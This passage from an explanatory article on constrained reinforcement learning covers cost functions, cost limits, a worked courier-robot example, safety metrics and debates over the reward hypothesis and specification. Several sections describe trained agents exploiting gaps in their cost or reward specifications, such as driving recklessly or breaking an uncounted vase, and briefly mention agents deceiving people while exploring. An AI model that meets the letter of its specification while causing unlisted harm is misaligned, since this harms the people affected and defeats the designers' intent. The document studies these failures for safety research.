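# Cost functions and constrained reinforcement learning as measures of safe behaviour

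## How rewards, costs and cost limits are defined

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system to do a task well while keeping some hazard within a stated limit. The system earns reward for progress on its task. Separately, it incurs a cost whenever it does something its designers have marked as unsafe, and training searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward while the average cost stays within the limit. Published experiments often use simulated robots that must reach a goal without touching fragile objects, or run without going too fast. Researchers report the cost alongside the reward and treat it as a measure of how safely the trained system behaves. Opinions differ on whether it is a good measure, partly because "the cost" can refer to several numbers that do not always match.

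### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, or *agent*, might be the control software of a delivery robot, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. The environment's *state* is a complete description of the situation. At each time step, the agent receives information about the state, often incomplete, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is higher when things are going better.

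OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online course, defines a *policy* as the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in a given state. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent samples. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

One run from a starting state to the end is an *episode*, and the sum of the rewards in it is the *return*. Chance enters through the starting state, through the way the environment responds, and through the policy's own draws if it is stochastic. The same policy therefore earns a different return each time, and training usually aims at the highest *expected* return, the average over an unlimited number of episodes. With $\pi$ for the policy and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$:

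$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, the probability of starting in each state and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. When reward is the only objective, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. With limits on costs, the optimal policy may need to choose between actions at random.

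### The cost function and the limit

A constrained Markov decision process also has a *cost function*, which gives each step a number $c_t$, and a *cost limit* $d$. In the simplest case, $c_t$ is 1 if something unsafe happened at that step and 0 if not.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this model as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents. The paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot incurs a cost for entering a marked hazard area, touching a vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button, or running into moving objects called gremlins. The experiments combined these costs into one signal, so a step cost 1 whether the robot nudged a single vase or did several forbidden things at once.

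Costs are also often based on speed. In the locomotion tasks of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step at which it moves faster than the task allows. This 0-or-1 cost is the same for a robot slightly over the speed limit as for one at double the limit. The mathematics also allows continuous costs. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions one that depends on the distance to the boundary of what is allowed.

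The sum of the costs in one episode is the *cost total*. It varies from episode to episode just as the return does, so the model works with its expected value, $J_c(\pi)$. The whole problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

A policy that meets the condition is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A problem may have several cost functions, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must then satisfy every limit.

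The designer chooses $d$. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows one unsafe step in forty on average. Later papers have kept this value, including *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* and *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), which applies the method to teams of agents.

The cost limit applies to the expected total cost, so any single episode may exceed it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this explicitly and notes that experimenters estimate the expectation by averaging over a finite number of test runs, because computing it exactly would take infinitely many episodes.

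### A courier with two routes

In a hypothetical example, a courier robot delivers one parcel per episode by one of two routes. The short route crosses a crowded square and earns a return of 10, but the robot is too close to a pedestrian on 40 of its steps, each of which has a cost of 1. The long route follows an empty service road and has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. The cost limit is $d = 25$.

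Always taking the short route is not feasible, since 40 is more than 25. Always taking the long route is feasible and earns 6. But the robot can also choose at random at the start of each trip. If it takes the short route with probability $p$, then

$$J_r = 10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p, \qquad J_c = 40p$$

The return rises with $p$, so the best policy sets $p$ as high as the limit permits. Since $40p \le 25$, the best value is $p = 0.625$, which gives an expected return of 8.5 and an expected total cost of exactly 25. The only feasible deterministic policy earns 6, so the optimal policy has to randomise. The problem's Lagrange multiplier is 0.1, since subtracting 0.1 from the return for each unit of cost makes the two routes equally good.

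On average, five trips in eight go through the square, and each of those has a total cost of 40. The average cost per trip is therefore 25, although no single trip has that total. Small tests of this policy would also be unreliable. In a test of eight trips, there is a 37% chance that six or more go through the square, which would give a measured average of 30 or above even though the policy meets its limit exactly.

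The need to randomise is general. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that if a problem with $M$ constraints has a feasible policy, it has an optimal one that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would. The proof covers problems that give later steps less weight. With one constraint, the policy needs at most one extra action, which for the courier is the second route. The courier example shows that a single constraint can make randomisation necessary, although *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) connects it with problems that have several.

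In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári uses a similar two-state example to show that, under a constraint, the best policy can depend on how often episodes start in each state, because the average that must stay within the limit also depends on this. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy can be best from every starting state. Szepesvári also shows that requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the value achieved, in the worst case by the whole difference in value between the best policy and the worst.

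Engineers may insist on a deterministic policy anyway. Szepesvári says randomisation is hard to justify where people expect accountability and explanations, as with self-driving cars. A pedestrian whom the courier brushed past in the square could fairly ask why it took the service road the day before. A fixed rota of five short trips in every eight would give the same averages without randomisation, but each episode in the model starts afresh, so a rota that runs across episodes does not count as a policy.

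The model comes from operations research, the mathematics of running systems such as queues and networks. Papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for it. Altman studied a single controller with several conflicting objectives, such as carrying as much network traffic as possible while keeping delays short. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, he showed that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and may be randomised. If the transition probabilities are known and the problem is not too large, linear programming will find this policy. Limiting the average cost is natural when the cost is a delay, but less obviously so when it is a near miss with a pedestrian.

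### Which number is "the cost"

The cost total as defined above gives every step equal weight. Many papers use a *discounted* total instead, in which the cost at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1:

$$J_c^{\gamma}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

Kushwaha and colleagues define the constraint this way, and so does *CSPO* (2026), which introduces a new training algorithm. OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting rewards: cash now is better than cash later, and an infinite sum may not converge without discounting. The convergence argument also applies to costs, but the cash argument mostly doesn't, since a collision at step 900 does as much damage as one at step 9.

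Discounting can change which of two robots looks safer. Suppose two courier robots each make a trip of 1,000 steps. The first has 30 unsafe steps at the start, and the second has 40 at the end. The undiscounted totals are 30 and 40, so the first looks safer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted totals are about 26 and 0.002, so the second looks much safer. Under a discounted limit of 25, the first robot would fail and the second would pass, although the second has more unsafe steps.

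Researchers often use both discounted and undiscounted totals in the same experiment. OpenAI notes that practitioners frequently aim to maximise the undiscounted return but apply a discount in the value functions, the learned estimates of future return that guide training. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* describes the same arrangement for costs, with discounted targets in training and undiscounted totals in evaluation. Training therefore reduces a slightly different quantity from the one reported in the results.

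The effect of discounting a cost limit depends on the algorithm. *SaFormer* (2023) compared methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, using a discounted limit of 400 and an undiscounted limit of 4,300. With the discounted limit, the new method was only competitive with its rivals, but every rival broke the constraint when the limit was undiscounted. The paper attributes two of these failures to Q-learning, the estimation technique those methods use, which became extremely unstable without discounting.

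Both totals describe a policy at one moment, normally the end of training. The *cost rate* covers the whole training run. It is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. Ray and colleagues argued for reporting it because an agent that learns by trial and error may cause harm while it learns. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths roughly comparable, although a very long run can dilute high early costs. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of $d = 25$, a run whose average episode just met the limit has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025.

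They conceded that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, though the steady one is plainly better. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports a different training measure that counts only the cost above the limit. It averages this overshoot over the run and divides by the limit $d$, so 0 means the agent never exceeded the limit and 0.5 means the overshoot averaged half the limit.

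Three invented training runs show how much these measures can differ. Each run has 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The fast-learning run averages a total cost of 150 per episode for the first 2,000 episodes and 10 after that. The steady run stays at 24 throughout. The swinging run has a total cost of 48 in half its episodes and 0 in the other half, and happens to end at 0.

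| Training run | Final cost total | Cost rate | Overshoot, as in CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.038 | 1.00 |
| Steady | 24 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Swinging | 0 | 0.024 | 0.46 |

All three finished policies are feasible. The steady run ranks last on final cost total, first on overshoot, and level with the swinging run on cost rate. Overshoot has its own flaw, because it doesn't distinguish the steady run at 24 from a run that stayed at 2 throughout. Both score 0. Ray and colleagues therefore preferred to count every cost, arguing that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk, whether they fall above or below the limit.

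Excess over the limit and cost rate can also rank algorithms differently in real results, though by smaller margins. Ray and colleagues averaged results for PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian over 18 Safety Gym environments, scaling each measure so that an agent trained without any limit scores 1. TRPO-Lagrangian finished with the smaller excess over the limit, 0.018 against 0.026, but had the higher cost rate, 0.265 against 0.245. These gaps are small and rest on three random seeds per environment, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is safer.

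The sum of costs over training and the cost rate can lead to different conclusions about which algorithm is safer. The algorithm in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* accumulated a cost of roughly 23,000 over a million steps on one task, a cost rate of 0.023. An algorithm that needed ten million steps at the same rate would accumulate ten times the total cost before reaching a finished policy. The paper observes that faster learning reduces the total cost of reaching a policy without making individual steps safer. For tasks in which the harm is irreversible, it suggests also counting the episodes that exceeded the cost limit.

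Agents that learn only from recorded data take no steps of their own in training, so they have no cost rate to report. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the field's usual practice of dividing the cost total by the limit and averaging the result over three limits. This average can be below 1 even when the agent exceeds one of the limits. For example, an agent with cost totals of 40, 16 and 32 under limits of 20, 40 and 80 scores 0.93, although its cost under the strictest limit was twice what was allowed.

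Where training takes place largely determines which of these numbers matters most. *SB-TRPO* (2025) assumes a simulator or another controlled setting where mistakes do no harm, and evaluates only the finished policy, so the cost rate matters little. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world as tasks became too complex to simulate. The cost rate matters more there because costs incurred during training reflect events that affect real people.

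Researchers disagree about more than the choice of number, and the courier example illustrates three views of the method. Ray and colleagues defend keeping cost separate from reward because a designer can set a limit of 25 before training and check it afterwards, whereas nobody could have known in advance that the two routes tie at a penalty of 0.1. Critics concerned with alignment, the question of whether an agent acts as people intend, reply that somebody still had to decide to count closeness to pedestrians. If that rule is wrong or incomplete, the robot can stay within its limit and still do harm. A third group objects to limiting the average cost. The optimal courier sends five trips in eight through the square at a cost of 40 each. If the steps in the square are actually dangerous, *SB-TRPO* would set the limit at zero, while others would limit the cost of the worst episodes.

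## The case for separating safety costs from the task reward

Ray and colleagues argue that designers should specify safety separately from the task and express it as a limit, a proposal that Achiam (2021) repeated in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The argument starts from ordinary engineering practice, where making a system safer means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. For example, a safety engineer can decide how close people may come to a moving robot arm without deciding how many assembled widgets would make up for a broken wrist. A designer who combines the task and safety in one reward function has to make that second decision, because the function must assign relative weights to production and injury.

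### Choosing an outcome instead of a price

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets a fixed fine before training. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may still be the most profitable policy, and OpenAI reports seeing this kind of behaviour in agents trained without constraints. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

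The courier robot shows why the right penalty is hard to choose in advance. Suppose its designer drops the cost limit and subtracts a fixed penalty from the return for each unsafe step. The short route then scores 10 minus 40 times the penalty, and the long route scores 6. The robot goes through the square on every trip if the penalty is below 0.1, for an average cost of 40, and stays on the service road if it is above 0.1, for a cost of 0. A designer who wants an average cost of 25 therefore can't calculate a penalty that produces it.

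The break-even penalty also depends on the task reward. If the short route earned 14 instead of 10, the break-even penalty would double to 0.2. With a penalty of 0.15, the robot would then enter the square every time, although the same penalty kept it out before. A cost limit of 25 would allow the same amount of cost before and after the change.

This argument depends on the designer not knowing the environment in detail. Anyone who knows the return and cost of both routes can calculate the figure of 0.1. But people mostly use reinforcement learning when they don't have those numbers, so they have to guess a penalty, train the agent and look at the result. Ray and colleagues note that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, while too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. They add that even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't limit what happens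 during training. With a cost limit, the designer can at least state a safety requirement for training, although Ray and colleagues concede that the constrained model does not by itself provide a way of meeting it.

A limit is easiest to choose when it has a physical unit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, mention controlling a wireless transmitter, which engineers can formulate as minimising average power subject to a bound on average delay. An engineer can find out how many milliseconds of delay are acceptable on a phone call much more easily than how many watts a millisecond is worth. The advantage is smaller for a limit such as 25 unsafe steps per episode, which doesn't correspond to any outside standard.

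### Saturation and transfer

Cost limits also suit requirements that can be fully met. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A fixed penalty still reduces the agent's reward for every unit of cost, even after the agent reaches this point. Under a cost limit, the agent is free to pursue its task once its average cost is low enough.

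Saturation is plausible for transmission delay, since callers don't notice a delay that is short enough. It is less plausible for the courier, whose best policy uses all 25 unsafe steps it is allowed per trip. Cutting that to 15 would presumably make pedestrians safer. Saturation is also hard to reconcile with Ray and colleagues' reason for counting costs below the limit, which is that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. If that is right, risk keeps falling below the limit, and the limit is better understood as the amount of risk the designer has decided to accept.

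Ray and colleagues' argument about transfer is more speculative, and they present it as a conjecture. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling another product, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Specifying what to do separately from what not to do might therefore let designers reuse the prohibitions, and might make safety requirements easier to learn from human data. They use this argument to answer critics who think that constraints only move the specification problem. The rule clearly carries over between tasks, but a detector for it may not, because a program that recognises a blow from one robot's arm may miss one from a different machine.

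They also reject two alternatives to a separate cost. One is to limit the variance of the return or require that the return stay above some minimum. This confuses safety with task performance, since a robot can earn a steady return while repeatedly hitting people. The other is to call an agent safe if it can undo everything it does. That works in some robotics problems, but it also rules out good irreversible actions, such as handing over a parcel that a courier usually can't take back.

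### Can one reward function express a cost limit?

A defender of ordinary reinforcement learning could agree that cost limits are convenient but argue that they are unnecessary in principle. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If this is true, some reward function must express the goal "deliver parcels, but keep the average cost at or below 25".

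For the courier, the natural candidate is the return minus 0.1 per unit of cost, since 0.1 is the Lagrange multiplier. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, it scores

$$6 + 4p - 0.1 \times 40p = 6$$

for every value of $p$. The optimal mixture ties with always taking the short route, which breaks the limit, and with always taking the long one, which earns less than it could. So no fixed penalty singles out the mixture.

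In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a constrained problem can be solved by maximising a single reward that combines the task reward with the safety costs. The optimal policy of the constrained problem does maximise the combined reward, but many other policies may maximise it too. At least one of the maximisers is always deterministic, so maximising the combined reward isn't enough when every deterministic policy is worse for the constrained problem than the best randomised one. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins the same amount on average, but only an equal mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

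The same problem arises in tasks other than choosing between two routes. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the areas, where it can either stay or go back. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step in each area earns some fixed weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two areas. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that area for good. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. The right policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, which gives each place a third of the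 time, but no choice of weights makes it earn more than every other policy.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. He also reads it as advice to researchers that progress will be fastest if they work on single-objective problems first. He has some sympathy for this reading, because single-reward algorithms remain useful in constrained problems if the weights on the objectives are continually readjusted.

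### What the hypothesis requires

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out exactly what conditions someone's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The preferences are between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if they can be represented by a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

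Bowling and colleagues use a small example with four histories to show that a constrained objective can violate independence and continuity. The courier example also shows the violation of independence. With a cost limit of 25, the long route ranks above the short one because the short one exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin before each trip, taking the chosen route on heads and the long route on tails. Choosing the long route still gives a return of 6 and a cost of 0. Choosing the short route now gives an average return of 8 and an average cost of 20, which is within the limit, so it ranks higher. Independence forbids this reversal because the coin toss adds the same alternative to both choices.

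Continuity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the optimal mixture of routes, B the long route and C the short route. The optimal mixture already reaches the limit, so adding any chance of the short route makes it infeasible. It then ranks below the long route, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These violations of independence can count against either the reward hypothesis or the constraint. Many economists and philosophers regard independence as a requirement of rationality, and it does seem odd that a coin toss should make the crowded square acceptable. This happens because the constraint limits an average. A limit on every trip would rule out the short route with or without the coin. The example is therefore a reason to question average limits, but it does little to weaken the case for a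 separate cost function.

A single Markov reward also cannot express some tasks that involve no costs. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories, and proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. In a smaller example, an agent with two states and two actions must use each action in exactly one state. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too.

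Two limits can handle the smaller case. If the agent visits the two states equally often, the designer can require it to take each action on at most half of its steps. The only deterministic policies that comply are the two acceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that several reward functions together can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies.

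Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could express, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These environments are tiny and artificial, so the shares mean little for robots, but the failures don't depend on specially constructed examples. The paper also reports that when the environment is known and finite, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Ray and colleagues say designers lack this kind of calculation, and it requires detailed knowledge of the environment that designers usually don't have.

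### Limits and other ways of combining objectives

Constrained reinforcement learning is closely related to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives several rewards and needs a rule for combining them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't reproduce a rule that maximises one reward subject to a minimum on another, except in the trivial cases where no policy can exceed the minimum, every policy already meets it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

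The proof requires the single reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original rule. A weaker requirement is that the reward make one chosen policy optimal, which a Markov reward can do for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, a penalty of 5 makes the long route optimal for the courier. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. The courier's optimal policy under the original rule is randomised, so the weaker result doesn't cover it.

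Different rules would send the courier to different places:

| Rule for combining return and cost | What the courier does | Expected return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.05 | Always the short route | 10 | 40 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.15 | Always the long route | 6 | 0 |
| Lowest cost first, return only to break ties | Always the long route | 6 | 0 |
| Highest return with an average cost of at most 25 | Short route on five trips in eight | 8.5 | 25 |

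Ray and colleagues prefer the constrained version because its limit marks the saturation point. They say the multi-objective version has no standard way to do this. Skalse and Abate define multi-objective problems broadly enough to include limits, so the difference is partly one of vocabulary. The substantive choice is whether a rule should stop rewarding lower costs at some point.

Some people hold that injuries and deliveries have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals whose parts lack a common measure. A cost limit implies a trade-off between the parts, though it seems to respect such goals because the designer never states one. At the courier's optimum, allowing one more unit of average cost would raise the expected return by 0.1, and by setting the limit at 25 the designer accepts that rate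 without choosing it directly.

Cost functions share some of the weaknesses of rewards. Ray and colleagues say that well-designed cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, but they support this by citing the reward hypothesis, so results against the hypothesis weaken this part of their case. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express an instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start ..." in any one environment, but that in general no single reward can express it in all of them. A cost function that looks only at the current state and action has the same difficulty. If the instruction were given to a robot, for example, the designer would have to work out which rooms the robot can't get back from in each new building.

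### Giving the agent a record of its costs

All these negative results assume that the agent's states and actions are left unchanged. A single reward can do much more if the state also includes a record of past costs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the Lagrange multiplier to the state. They train the agent to do well at every value of the multiplier, then keep updating the multiplier while the agent is in use. The multiplier rises when the agent falls behind on a requirement and drops when the agent is ahead, so it serves as a record of the shortfall.

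In the courier's case, let the multiplier $\lambda$ start at 0 and change after each trip by 0.0015 times the difference between that trip's cost and 25. A short trip adds 0.0225, and a long one subtracts 0.0375. The robot takes the short route whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.1. It makes five short trips, which bring $\lambda$ to 0.1125, and then one long trip, which brings it down to 0.075. From then on, it repeats an eight-trip pattern with five short trips. The total cost never exceeds 25 times the number of trips by more than 80, and the long-run average is 25. This pattern is the fixed rota that the original model excluded. The robot no longer needs to randomise, and it could tell a pedestrian why it chose the square that day.

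Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent run this way meets its requirements in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the size of the updates. They also trained an agent to watch four areas for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee requires the updates to continue after training. If an engineer freezes the multiplier, the courier takes the same route every day.

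In that method, the reward still changes with the multiplier. Yu and colleagues add to the state a running tally of how far the agent has exceeded its limit, and keep the reward function fixed on this enlarged state. They subtract a penalty whenever a step increases the tally, and the agent gets the penalty back if it later reduces the excess. The penalty per unit of excess is zero while the agent is within its limit, grows as the excess builds up, and then levels off. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that both the total violation and the total reward lost grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the averages per step shrink towards zero and the difference between the two problems becomes negligible over a long run.

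*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining allowance to the state and enforces the limit with probability one, which is a stricter problem than the original. With an allowance of 25 on each trip, the courier could never take the short route, and its return would fall from 8.5 to 6. *Saute RL* acknowledges that such a requirement can be too restrictive for some applications. One trained policy can serve many limits, though, because the designer sets the starting allowance when the agent is used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) similarly records the cost so far and penalises the agent for exceeding the limit. It covers limits on averages as well as on bad outcomes.

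The reward hypothesis can therefore hold in a weaker form, where one reward is enough if the agent keeps the right records. But each of these methods still needs the designer to supply the limit, and the multiplier, tally or allowance only measures the agent's position relative to that limit. A meta-review that NeurIPS published for *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) argued that constraints can typically be built into the reward but are often much easier to specify directly.

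## The case that constraints only move the specification problem

With a limit on average cost, the designer doesn't have to decide how many deliveries make up for an injury, but still has to write the rule that says which events count as a cost. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that writing this rule is most of the difficulty. A cost function, like a reward function, can leave out something people care about. If nobody thought to list a harm, an agent can cause it in every episode and still have a total cost of 0.

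Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The familiar failure in reinforcement learning is a reward function that looks correct but encourages the wrong behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward function and adds cost functions, so the designer has more to specify. In the paper's words, critics charge that this is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Ray and colleagues also explain that many safety researchers distrust handwritten specifications altogether, because they tend to omit some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage a harmful one.

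### Harms that cost nothing

Safety Gym's cost functions leave out some collisions. In its Goal1 tasks, a robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazard areas. The scene also contains a vase, which the robot can hit at no cost. In the Push1 tasks, it can likewise hit a pillar at no cost. Hitting a vase does have a cost in the harder Goal2 tasks, so whether the same collision counts as unsafe depends on the task. Ray and colleagues document this openly, and the simulated collisions do no real damage, but a Goal1 robot's cost total doesn't show whether it hit the vase.

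The Push task in *CRAX* has a similar gap. The robot pushes a block into a goal region, and only contact between the robot and a hazard has a cost. The block passes through hazards freely. If the courier robot were pushing a trolley, and its cost function measured the distance from each pedestrian to the robot's body, the robot could keep well clear of everyone while the trolley ran over their feet. The designer presumably meant the cost function to cover whatever the robot was pushing as well, but training uses only the rule as written.

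An incomplete list of costs can make an unlisted harm more common. Suppose the direct route to a goal crosses a hazard area, and the only way around it is so narrow that the robot knocks over a vase. With no cost function, the robot drives through the hazard area and leaves the vase intact. If entering the hazard area has a cost but breaking the vase does not, the robot goes around and breaks the vase, and its total cost falls.

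These gaps are easy to close once somebody has noticed them, and a separate cost function has an advantage here. A designer can add a cost for vases with its own limit without changing anything else, whereas adding a penalty to a single reward may upset the balance between the existing terms. The advantage shrinks if the designer adds all the costs into one total, as Ray and colleagues did in their experiments, because the robot can then make up for hitting more vases by entering fewer hazards.

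### Learning the costs from people

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with the methods critics prefer. Techniques that learn a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function, so nobody has to write one by hand. They also conjecture that safety is easier to learn when "do"s and "don't"s are separate, because learning algorithms usually need less data when they can use a known structure in the problem to narrow the set of solutions they search.

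Learning the costs would help with harms that people recognise when they see them but would not have thought to list. Much of the critique still applies, however, because the missing information then comes from human judgements, and the same judgements could train a reward function. The judgements also have gaps. If nobody rated an episode with a broken vase, a learned cost function may get vases wrong. Only the conjecture about "do"s and "don't"s remains specific to constraints, and Ray and colleagues support it with a general argument but no experiment.

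Later evidence on that conjecture is thin and indirect. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) took up the idea that prohibitions should carry over between tasks. It used a signal about damage to the surroundings to train a separate safety agent meant to generalise across tasks, and tested the results in environments the agents had not trained on. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) studied agents that call software tools, and trained some of them on examples of both correct behaviour and what not to do. Adding the negative examples brought no improvement over ordinary training on the same correct ones. None of the trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when an instruction left it unclear. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, because negative examples are not a cost function with a limit, but it does show that adding examples of what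 not to do doesn't guarantee better learning.

### Are constraints part of the objective?

Evan Hubinger's *Exploring safe exploration* (2020), an Alignment Forum post, led to an exchange with Rohin Shah and Alex Ray about what this kind of research achieves. Hubinger would generally count constraints as part of the *base objective*, the function that training optimises, "only specified slightly differently". On this view, constrained reinforcement learning is mostly a way of writing objectives, so it belongs to *outer alignment*, the problem of giving training an objective that matches what people want. A mistake in the cost function would then be as serious as a mistake in the reward.

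Hubinger allowed one exception. During training, an algorithm often makes the agent try actions that may lower its reward in the current episode to do better in later ones. Hubinger thinks research on safe exploration is really about making these trials less damaging, for example by letting a car learn to avoid crashes without crashing. Constraints help with this to the extent that they restrict what the agent tries.

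Shah also placed Safety Gym's constraints in the base objective, but thought it practical to state them separately because building them into the reward means tuning a trade-off. Shah objected to using the name "safe exploration" for two problems that seemed nearly unrelated. One is stopping an agent from making mistakes, even by accident, and the other is stopping it from trying to deceive or hurt people as it explores. In the first, an engineer outside the system decides what counts as a mistake and can use that knowledge to guide training. Shah found this definition sensible for the machine learning of the time, such as a self-driving car that must never collide during training, but not for powerful AI systems.

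Constraints are meant to prevent accidents in this sense, but they only cover hazards the engineer knows about. For example, a robot that hits the vase in Goal1 isn't trying to harm anyone, and nothing in the objective marks the collision as a mistake. A low cost total is even weaker evidence about what an agent is trying to do than about whether it avoids accidents.

Ray, who worked on Safety Gym and commented under the name Aray, largely agreed with the discussion but expected the line between accidents and everything else to blur. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but its owners would also like it to avoid movements that wear out its joints, even though these aren't accidents. Ray predicted a smooth range between what people want and what they don't. Such a range is hard to divide into "do"s and "don't"s, because a cost of 0 or 1 can't represent slight wear. A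 continuous cost could, but somebody would have to decide how much wear is acceptable.

### A visible reward and a hidden score

An experimenter testing whether an agent does what its designers want, rather than what they specified, needs a second measure that the agent never receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments built around this idea. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells with a *reward function*, which the agent observes, and a *performance function*, which it doesn't. The performance function measures how well the agent did its task and whether it did so safely. The paper calls an environment a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical and the difficulty lies in earning the reward.

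The side-effects environment in "AI Safety Gridworlds" is a specification problem. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, but a box stands in its way. The direct route pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved out. Going round and pushing the box sideways takes two more steps, but the box can still be moved back. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, while the performance function subtracts 10 if it is in a corner and 5 if it is against a continuous wall.

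| Route | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Detour, box to the side | 43 | 43 |

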